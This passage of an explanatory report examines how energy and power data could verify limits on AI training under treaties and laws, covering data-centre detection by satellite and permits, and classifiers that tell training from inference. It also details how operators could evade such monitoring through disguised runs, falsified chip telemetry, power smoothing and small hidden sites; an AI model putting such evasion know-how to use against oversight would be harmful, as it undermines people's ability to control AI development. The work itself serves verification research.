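| 10<sup>22</sup> | Draft treaty, approval | 9.7 MWh | 1 MWh |

The US order counted all integer and floating-point operations equally, regardless of the length of the numbers. Under such a rule, a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic uses much less energy, but its run stays just as close to the threshold. Under an energy limit, the same switch would allow a larger run.

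Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The California law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027. An energy threshold would need the same kind of review, probably with a separate conversion between energy and computation for each type of chip and number format.

A fixed energy threshold may still work well as it ages if its purpose is to supervise the leading developers. It will keep covering the most advanced models because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. If the power of those runs keeps doubling about once a year, a run of the same length will use eight times as much energy after three years, far above a limit of 97 GWh. However, the threshold will also cover a growing number of less advanced models.

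A fixed threshold won't keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach indefinitely, because later developers can reach the same capability with less computing, and eventually their training runs fall below the limit. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but more companies and laboratories would then be able to break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make enforcement more expensive and, for some methods, impossible. They propose working out an "enforcement breaking point" for each method, the threshold below which the method stops working.

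A run at the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP probably already uses too little electricity for energy monitoring to detect. It takes 9.7 MWh on H100s, less than the 10.8 MWh the average American household used in 2022.

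## Can electricity and heat reveal an undeclared data centre?

A verifier can meter only the data centres it knows about. If a state leaves some sites off its declaration, the other parties to the agreement have to find them from outside. Private researchers already locate AI data centres and estimate their power from satellite images, permits and company statements. Their results show roughly how much an outsider can learn without the operator's help, although intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

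### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually starts its searches with a written lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Its researchers then spotted a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of Madison County, and found buildings there that matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same area.

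From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling units with fans on or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can recognise such features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres, but they generally need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on air-cooled chillers. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The pattern varies between countries, and in China, for instance, the substation is often inside a building.

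Sharp images are too expensive for searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one set of images covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. Epoch AI therefore uses free, coarser images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to look for cleared land and new buildings, and buys sharp ones to study particular sites.

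Permits provide some details that the images don't show. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and each generator's capacity. They often also include the site's address, owner and building plans. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less.

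Nearly all these leads come from published information, so Epoch AI's success is better evidence that outsiders can measure a large site than that they can find an undeclared one.

### From fans to megawatts

To measure a site, the researchers first identify the type of cooling. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of the units. Epoch AI has compared these features with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The rest is simple arithmetic:

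IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1, because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is PUE calculated from power capacity instead of energy. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

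At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow gives a cooling capacity of 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the model's figure. The IT power is less certain, because the cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's computers could draw from about 175 to 210 megawatts.

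Omaha is one of only two sites where Epoch AI could check its estimate against the true cooling capacity, and both estimates matched almost perfectly. At other sites it compared the model with less certain figures, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. However, the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same data, so it may do worse at new sites. The margin given earlier for Epoch AI's power estimates in general, a factor of 1.4, is a more cautious guide than that range. Manufacturers' specifications would allow a wider margin, with the true cooling capacity as little as half or as much as twice the estimate.

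The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

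Using several independent sources makes a large mistake less likely. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Some come from published figures and others from the cooling equipment or the chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

All these figures describe capacity. A half-empty hall can have as many cooling units as a full one, so an outsider who counts fans can't tell whether a site draws the usual 60–80% of its capacity or much less.

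Satellite images reveal even less about the chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts would struggle to work out the number, type or power use of the chips from images. Epoch AI has since shown that analysts can roughly estimate the power use. But it usually infers the type of chip from ownership and sales data, by checking which chips the company had bought about three months before the building opened.

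### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Most of Epoch AI's sites are in the United States, where permits and company reports are easy to find. Sites in China are harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, covers one of the country's largest AI data centres, near Hohhot. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s.

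The researchers used small details in the images to judge when each building started operating. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears. Cooling towers in use can also produce visible clouds of water droplets.

| Image | Evidence that buildings were operating | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 MW |
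| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1 but not Building 4, which still had a crane over it | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 MW |

A turning fan is good evidence that a building is giving off heat, but not of how much. Epoch AI estimates the amount using a reported figure for the surrounding district, where about 76% of the racks are said to be in use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put the site's IT power capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts, including a fourth building that was not yet operating in August. Taking 76% of that gives 217 megawatts, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens. The reported figure therefore lowers the estimate by about a quarter, and satellites cannot check it.

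Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the study, gives two figures that can be used to check the cooling estimate of 286 megawatts. The substation has a capacity of 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. The estimate falls between them, so a very large error is unlikely. But all three figures are capacities, so they don't show how much power the site actually uses.

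Horinger also shows that power is a poor guide to computing capacity when the chips are unfamiliar. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger but 14 times as much computing capacity, because Horinger uses Huawei chips, which are less efficient. An analyst who assumed the same chips at both sites would estimate Horinger's capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate.

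Horinger was a test of measuring a publicly known site. Huawei had announced it, work began after an official ceremony, and the local government published a notice when the fourth building was complete. Less prominent Chinese sites are harder to count. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count for the research firm SemiAnalysis covers more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds and totals over 24 gigawatts.

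### How much the searches miss

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's coverage had grown to 46% of world capacity, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%.

The other half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also says that many data centres below 100 megawatts could be missing, and that together they might hold a lot of computing capacity.

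Epoch AI can estimate how much its list is missing by comparing it with the number of AI chips sold. It could not do this from the images alone. A government searching for undeclared sites without good chip records would therefore have no way to tell when it had found them all.

The IEA's satellite tracking, described earlier, found about as many AI sites as Epoch AI's list, with a similar total capacity. This agreement gives some support to the size estimates for the best-known sites, but it is little evidence about unknown ones, because both organisations probably began with many of the same publicly announced projects.

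Outsiders are better at measuring existing buildings than at predicting when new ones will open. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass a gigawatt of total power by July 2026. A year later, by its figures, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had done so and Stargate Abilene was close. Microsoft's site near Atlanta had about 760 megawatts, and Meta's Prometheus had no more than that. A verifier would therefore need new images regularly, even of sites it had already measured.

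Company statements are not a reliable substitute. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite images for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. It found inconsistencies between the announcements and the activity on the ground.

### What infrared images add

Ordinary images show that a site has cooling units or generators, and infrared images can show whether that equipment is warm and therefore probably running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre has started operating and what kind of cooling and power equipment it has.

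In 2025, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's site were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that opposed the turbines, then published thermal images from a flight over the site that showed 33 of them giving off heat.

This was an unusually easy case because gas turbines stand outdoors and release exhaust at several hundred degrees Celsius, and the photographer knew where to look. A data centre's cooling equipment is much harder to spot because it releases heat at only slightly above the outdoor air temperature.

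Thermal images can't measure a data centre's power directly. A roof that is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings radiates roughly 60 watts more per square metre. A 2,000-square-metre roof, large enough to cover about 10 megawatts of AI chips, would therefore radiate an extra 0.12 megawatts, or about 1% of the heat the site gives off. Nearly all the rest leaves in moving air or water vapour. Two sites could look equally warm in an infrared image even if one used several times as much power as the other.

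Satellite images of heat are also blurred. The free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, so a building of 2,000 square metres fills a fifth of one pixel. If the building were 10 °C warmer than the land around it, the pixel would look only 2 °C warmer, and a car park in the sun can easily make that much difference. A gigawatt campus fills many pixels and is much easier to see, but its size already makes it obvious in ordinary images.

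Warmer ground around a new data centre is weak evidence of what happens inside. Roofs and asphalt get hotter in sunlight than the fields they replace, so a new warehouse would also warm the surface. Using thermal images taken at night, or comparing images from before and after the computers start, reduces this problem. Even then, the images only show a source of heat, which might be a factory.

Aircraft and drones get much sharper images than satellites and can view a building from the side. But unlike satellites, they need permission to fly over a country. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can close its airspace to them, and states are the most likely operators of large secret sites.

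### Electricity records as a search tool

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how an investigator could search electricity companies' records for customers with a high, steady load. Offices and shops use much less power at night, while many data centres run around the clock.

Many other businesses also have steady loads, which makes an undeclared data centre harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Their average capacity, 75 megawatts, is that of a substantial AI data centre. Hourly records of power use can't distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data centre, because both run chips day and night.

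A search for steady loads would also miss some AI data centres. Sites that mainly run finished models for users have daily peaks and may look more like ordinary businesses. A site that makes its own electricity takes less from the grid or none. In Memphis, the electricity company's records would not have included the output of the gas turbines that showed up clearly in the infrared images.

Electricity records are still useful for listing places to check. If the list contains a few hundred large customers, inspectors can compare it with business registers and satellite images, then visit any sites that remain unexplained.

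### Why small sites are so hard to find

Whether any of this works depends mostly on size. Above the limit of about 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten give for these methods, outsiders can find most sites if nobody is trying to hide them. Below it, the chances fall sharply:

| Computing capacity | Power | Visible cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
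| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre stands out because it needs far more cooling than is usual for a building its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 100-kilowatt site stands out less because it uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

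The number of candidate sites grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, but inspectors could visit that many. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, which in electricity records would be mixed in with millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

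The evidence for a boundary at 10 megawatts is weak. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that uses satellite images to identify data centres. In a test, the program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but there were only four below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that identified half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The test also included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the boundary could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

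The boundary could also be too low for some designs. Amazon's standard buildings probably draw well over 10 megawatts, but they lack the outdoor fans that make other data centres recognisable. Sites with the newest racks may not need cooling towers, because those racks can be cooled with much warmer water.

A program that searches a whole country must also avoid false alarms. If it examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to follow up 10,000 false leads, far more than the number of large data centres in the world. Satellite images are therefore most useful for checking places that are already suspected because of other evidence.

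Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

More efficient chips allow more computing to go undetected. Heat and electricity reveal how much power a site uses, so the smallest site that outsiders can find will stay at about 10 megawatts unless their methods improve. With the assumptions used earlier, a 10-megawatt site full of H100s would need about 13 months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With Rubin chips and 8-bit arithmetic, it would need about six weeks. A 1-megawatt site with Rubin chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four days, and it would probably be indistinguishable from a hotel in satellite images.

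The chip tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten propose would keep the search manageable, because governments would have to look for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement began. Any site they missed would then be limited to the chips it already had.

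## Can a power meter tell what the chips are doing?

Once inspectors have found a data centre and attached a meter, they still need to know what the chips are doing. They can't work this out from total power, because a site that draws 100 megawatts could be training a new model or answering questions from millions of users, which is called inference. Agreements such as the draft treaty would restrict large training runs much more than inference, so inspectors have to distinguish the two. They may be able to do this from how the power changes from second to second.

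### Why training has a rhythm

A training run adjusts a model's parameters in many thousands of rounds, called iterations. In each one, the chips draw close to full power while they work through their shares of the examples and much less while they exchange results. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished, so they stay in step, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with theirs.

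*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes H100 training in which each iteration takes one to ten seconds. This is a frequency of 0.1–1 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

According to the same paper, 100,000 H100s could make a site's load swing by about 67 megawatts if each chip alternated between 700 watts and about 100, and the power supply added losses of 10%. The real swing may be smaller, because chips that exchange data are not completely idle. If their power fell by only 30%, the swing would be about 23 megawatts.

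The swing is so large because the chips go through the cycle in step. If 100,000 chips went through the same cycle independently, their ups and downs would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically vary by only about 0.2 megawatts.

Inference has no shared rhythm of this kind, because a server adds new requests to its workload and drops finished ones at every step.

### Swings that grid operators already see

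Grid operators must keep supply and demand balanced at every moment, so they care about these swings whatever the chips are doing. Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft told a November 2024 workshop that training causes enormous power swings that can destabilise the grid, according to the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from a US government laboratory, describes two ways the swings can do damage. Generators in different regions naturally swing slightly against each other, at roughly 0.1–1 Hz. A training run whose power draw varies at the same frequency can make this movement grow, as well-timed pushes do to a child's swing. Faster variations, between about 5 and 59 Hz, can twist the shafts of nearby turbines back and forth and gradually wear them out.

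On 4 May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that large customers had suddenly cut their load, and that NERC had also seen significant oscillations that develop within seconds and leave little or no time to respond. The alert lists seven actions for grid companies. The companies had to answer questions about these actions by August, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that they face no penalty for not taking them. In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals on computing loads to the federal regulator, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

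Some grid companies have proposed limits on swings in power draw. Chatterjee and colleagues report that ERCOT, in Texas, wants to forbid repeated changes of more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. About 15,000 H100s swinging between idle and full power could exceed that limit. American Transmission Company proposes a limit of 25 megawatts, which about 37,500 H100s could reach in the same way.

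These concerns are good evidence that a training run's rhythm is visible outside the building. They also give operators a reason to remove it.

### Readings from the chip

The most detailed readings come from the chip itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report as standard, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the amount of data moving in and out of the chip. Rahman and Tajdari collected all nine once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

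They used the readings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Its 400 decision trees vote on whether a chip is training a model. Given 30 seconds of readings, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

Later papers describe the 98.2% figure in different ways. It comes from ordinary cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest. No run appeared in both parts, but different runs of the same program could be split between them. The data also included 421 training runs that the researchers had disguised, so the classifier had usually seen other examples of the same disguise.

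Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) wrongly gives 98.2% as the average for kinds of disguise the classifier had never seen. Rahman and Tajdari report 95.2% for that harder test, or 92.2% if it includes operators who know how the classifier works. An early version of the classifier averaged 97.6% on ordinary programs it had not seen before.

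When the researchers trained the classifier on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time on undisguised work. A regulator might therefore not need a new classifier for every generation of chips.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. The classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a chip that ran inference all day would set off about 88 false alarms in 2,880 half-minute periods. A verifier would have to combine results from many periods, or many chips, before acting.

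Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason why training should stand out. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much computing as running the model forwards, so training needs about three times as much energy as inference for each token. But a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip running inference could draw the same power as one that is training if it processed three times as many tokens, so the classifier needs the other readings too.

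The method also depends on genuine readings, but an operator controls the software that reports them and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that the chip would need protected hardware to take the readings, sign them and run the monitoring program. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that is building sensors outside the chip to avoid this weakness.

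### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. The verifier could own such a probe and so wouldn't have to trust the operator's software.

They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip, and 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three forms of training. Their classifier first decides whether the chip is doing AI work and then whether that work is training or inference. It sorted 97% of the recordings correctly, even though it had not seen the language model before. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55% of them.

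The probe doesn't detect the once-a-second rhythm, both because it responds only to variations faster than 34 Hz and because a chip working alone doesn't have to wait for others. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stood out mostly when the chip updated the model's parameters. Memory limits the speed of this step, so the chip's circuits are less busy and its power briefly dips.

A verifier could use a cheaper recorder, because the classifier did almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, or about 39,000 a second. But this approach needs a probe for every chip at the site.

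The experiment was also easier than real monitoring in some ways. The models had only 4 to 21 billion parameters, and the researchers set up the training so that every recording included at least one complete update. If a large training run updates its parameters only every ten seconds, many five-second recordings would not include an update. The verifier could record for longer, but Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test that. They also used only one chip, so nobody knows whether the same classifier would work on another accelerator model.

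### A meter for the whole site

A meter at the site boundary is much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for such a meter and tests it on simulated data centres. In the simulation, one large job takes up 90% of the AI computing, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The operator has declared that the large job is inference, and the method has to determine whether it is training instead.

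The method first looks for rhythms in a five-minute power trace. It cuts the trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and calculates the spectrum of each, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. Pieces of this length can separate frequencies 0.0625 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequencies in the range the researchers searched, from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. A training run with 0.9 iterations a second produces a peak near 0.9 Hz in every piece.

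The second step is to measure how far each frequency stands out:

L = ln(S ÷ S<sub>median</sub>)

Here S is the strength of the variation at one frequency, and S<sub>median</sub> is the median strength across all frequencies in the same piece. A frequency 20 times as strong as the median has an L of about 3, and one at the median has an L of 0. Because the method compares frequencies within a piece, it ignores slow changes in the site's total power.

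The peak's frequency changes during a run, because one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. The verifier therefore can't simply average the pieces, as it could if the frequency were constant. Plotted over time, the peak forms a line that drifts up and down.

The third step therefore looks for the best path, which consists of one frequency for each piece. Each path receives a score:

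V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps it moves) ÷ number of pieces

The subtraction penalises jumps because a real training run usually speeds up or slows down gradually, whereas random noise is strongest at a different frequency in each piece. A path that follows a line 20 times as strong as the median and moves ten steps in total would score (36 × 3 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 2.7.

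With 23 frequencies and 36 pieces, there are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path with about 18,500 comparisons. For each of the 23 frequencies in a piece, it keeps only the best path ending there, then finds the best way to extend those paths to the next piece. Engineers have long used this technique to follow faint sounds in sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

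The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Even pure noise has a best path, so a positive score alone means little. Kimpson and colleagues simulated many sites where the large job was inference, and set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of the simulated traces exceeded. One typical inference trace scored 0.73.

With this threshold, the method detected every openly run training job when the job's rhythm was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% when it wandered most. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of the jobs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 Hz, so the method has to follow the line as it moves.

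A false-alarm rate of 1% is still too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining the evidence from successive periods:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

Here p is roughly the share of simulated periods without a large training run that score at least as high as the period in question. The verifier multiplies the values of e together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable period with a p of 0.5 multiplies the product by about 0.7, which weakens the evidence of a large training run. A suspicious period with a p of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five of these in a row, or 25 minutes, would set off the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, there were three false alarms.

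The three studies measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

| Study | Where it measures | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | In the chip, once a second | 1 to 8 real chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On one chip's cable, 10 million times a second | 1 real chip | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and other work |
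| Kimpson and colleagues | At the site's supply, 20 times a second | Simulated sites | At least 96% of open training detected, with 1% false alarms |

The first two studies show that training and inference look different on real chips, but neither used the rhythm of thousands of chips working in step, so they don't confirm the third study's result. In all three, disguising a training run made it harder to detect but generally left the operator with less computing power.

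### What the meter must be able to do

The simulated meter took 20 readings a second, but two were enough. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because a meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a rhythm correctly.

Averaging matters as well, because many meters report the average power over a short period. If the period is one second and the chips go through one cycle a second, every average covers exactly one cycle and comes out the same. The share of a swing that survives averaging is:

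|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Here f is the frequency of the swing and τ is the averaging period. Averaging over half a second leaves 64% of a 1 Hz swing, and averaging over one second removes it entirely. In the simulation, the method detected 94% of training with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages.

Two readings a second were enough partly because the simulated meter had no filter to remove fast variations. Rhythms above 1 Hz showed up at false, lower frequencies, where the method could still find them. A meter with a sharp filter would need at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

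A meter that samples too slowly can also mislead the verifier by showing a false frequency. In October 2024, ERCOT noticed an oscillation from a large cryptocurrency mine. Chatterjee and colleagues report that an instrument taking 30 readings a second showed a swing of 25 megawatts at about 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder there showed 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz. A meter that took an instantaneous reading twice a second would have recorded the same oscillation at between 0.5 and 1 Hz, and the verifier could have mistaken it for training. A verifier should therefore use a much faster meter than the minimum, or one with a suitable filter.

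Most data centres and grid companies use slower equipment day to day. Grid control systems usually update every one to five seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a study of one of Meta's data centres, reports that the company's monitoring system reads even its critical equipment only about every three seconds.

But grid companies also own phasor measurement units, which track voltage and current and report at least 30 times a second. They work well between 0.1 and 2 Hz, which covers the range that Kimpson and colleagues search. The US Department of Energy is encouraging grid companies to combine them with even faster recorders at large data centres (Jenkins, 2026, *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*). A verifier could therefore use a familiar type of instrument.

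### Other loads with a rhythm

A rhythm in the power shows that something at the site is repeating, but not that a model is learning. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with five simulated loads that had a training-like rhythm but weren't training:

- a program that goes through every step of training but discards the updates
- a program that calculates how the parameters should change but never changes them
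- a non-AI calculation that repeats at a similar pace
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- an inference service that receives its requests in regular bursts

Expanded versions of the verifier used eight measures of each trace and three ways of combining them, but every version still labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier wouldn't help, because no meter can distinguish two programs that produce the same power trace.

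Some of these loads could easily occur at an honest site. Offline inference, in which a company runs a model over a large set of documents or test questions, can have a regular cycle because nobody is waiting for individual answers. A real A100 also showed a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz, caused by the chip's own power control. This rhythm should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate chips would not keep in step. The combined swing from 10,000 chips would be only about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times for synchronised training.

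Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier keep a list of known harmless rhythms for each site. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep similar lists of interference from their own instruments. To make the list, the verifier would need access to the site and its hardware before monitoring began.

An agreement might let a site fine-tune existing models or train small ones, and these jobs have a rhythm too. The method can detect the rhythm, but it can't measure the model's size or how much computing the run has used. An alarm is therefore only a reason to ask the operator which job produced the rhythm.

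### When the load has been smoothed

Power smoothing could be a bigger obstacle than false alarms, because operators have good reasons to use it. At Meta's 150-megawatt data centre, with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, Ardestani and colleagues found that a single large training job could make the whole site's power draw swing substantially. To protect the grid and its own equipment, Meta developed software that steadies the chips' power draw. The software removed the training pulses from the site's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%.

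Batteries can have a similar effect. The rack design in *EasyRider* combines them with electrical filters. When a rack's power suddenly falls by 80%, the draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds.

*Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) shows that a smoother that responds in proportion to the load weakens the rhythm without changing its frequency. A simple smoother of this kind with a 30-second time constant would reduce a once-a-second swing by a factor of about 190. The 67-megawatt swing of 100,000 H100s would shrink to about 0.35 megawatts, which other changes in the site's load could easily hide.

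Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing. Equipment that removed half the swing had almost no effect on detection. With equipment that removed 90–100% of the swing near the middle of the search range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. They didn't test smoothing strong enough to flatten the load completely, which would leave nothing for an outside meter to detect.

For sites with batteries, they suggest putting a meter between the batteries and the chips, where the load still varies. A meter on the batteries would also work, because the batteries have to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the batteries are inside the racks, as in *EasyRider*, the verifier needs meters there too. Neither position would help much if the site used software like Meta's, which makes the chips themselves draw steady power.

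Grid rules will probably make smoothing more common. The limits on power swings that grid companies propose would require it at many large training sites, unless operators reduce the swings another way. A government that wanted to monitor training would have to plan for this, for example by requiring operators to declare their smoothing equipment and leave room for a meter between it and the chips.

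### From simulation to a real data centre

Nobody has yet published a test of the site-level method on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from Ko and Zhu, who developed it in 2025 to study grid stability. The model's main features, such as an oscillation near 1 Hz and a drop of about 30% in power while chips exchange results, come from published measurements. Ko and Zhu reported that the model's power traces looked similar to real ones, but they couldn't check the match in detail because companies keep measurements of whole sites secret.

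The model of inference has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how such services schedule their work, and they chose the size of its fluctuations. They made inference noisy so that the test wouldn't be too easy. But if real inference is more rhythmic than their model, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%. A verifier could correct for this by setting the threshold from recordings made while a site was known to be running only inference.

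The simulation may also assume iterations that are too short. Its training runs complete 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second, whereas iterations of up to ten seconds are normal for H100s. A run with five-second iterations repeats at 0.2 Hz, which is below the range the method searches, though it might leave weaker signals at multiples of that frequency. The verifier could search lower frequencies too, but it would have to cut the power trace into longer pieces, which makes a drifting frequency harder to follow.

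Experiments on one chip can't settle these questions. Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm on a single A100, but it changed the chip's power by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another attempt to recognise training from power readings, also used a single GPU.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment. Companies such as Meta could provide a quicker test by sharing second-by-second power data from sites where they know which jobs were running. The recordings would also need to include ordinary inference, where the simulation is least reliable, and smoothed training, because the simulation leaves out the strongest forms of smoothing.

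## Does the power supply limit AI, and could governments rely on that limit?

Electricity is already what AI developers lack most in much of the United States and Europe, which would make it easier for a government to hold AI back by limiting the electricity developers can get. But developers everywhere are also short of memory chips, and those who can't get a grid connection have several ways around the problem.

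### What developers are waiting for

A developer can put up a data centre in one to two years, according to Spencer and Singh, but getting power to it often takes much longer:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 |

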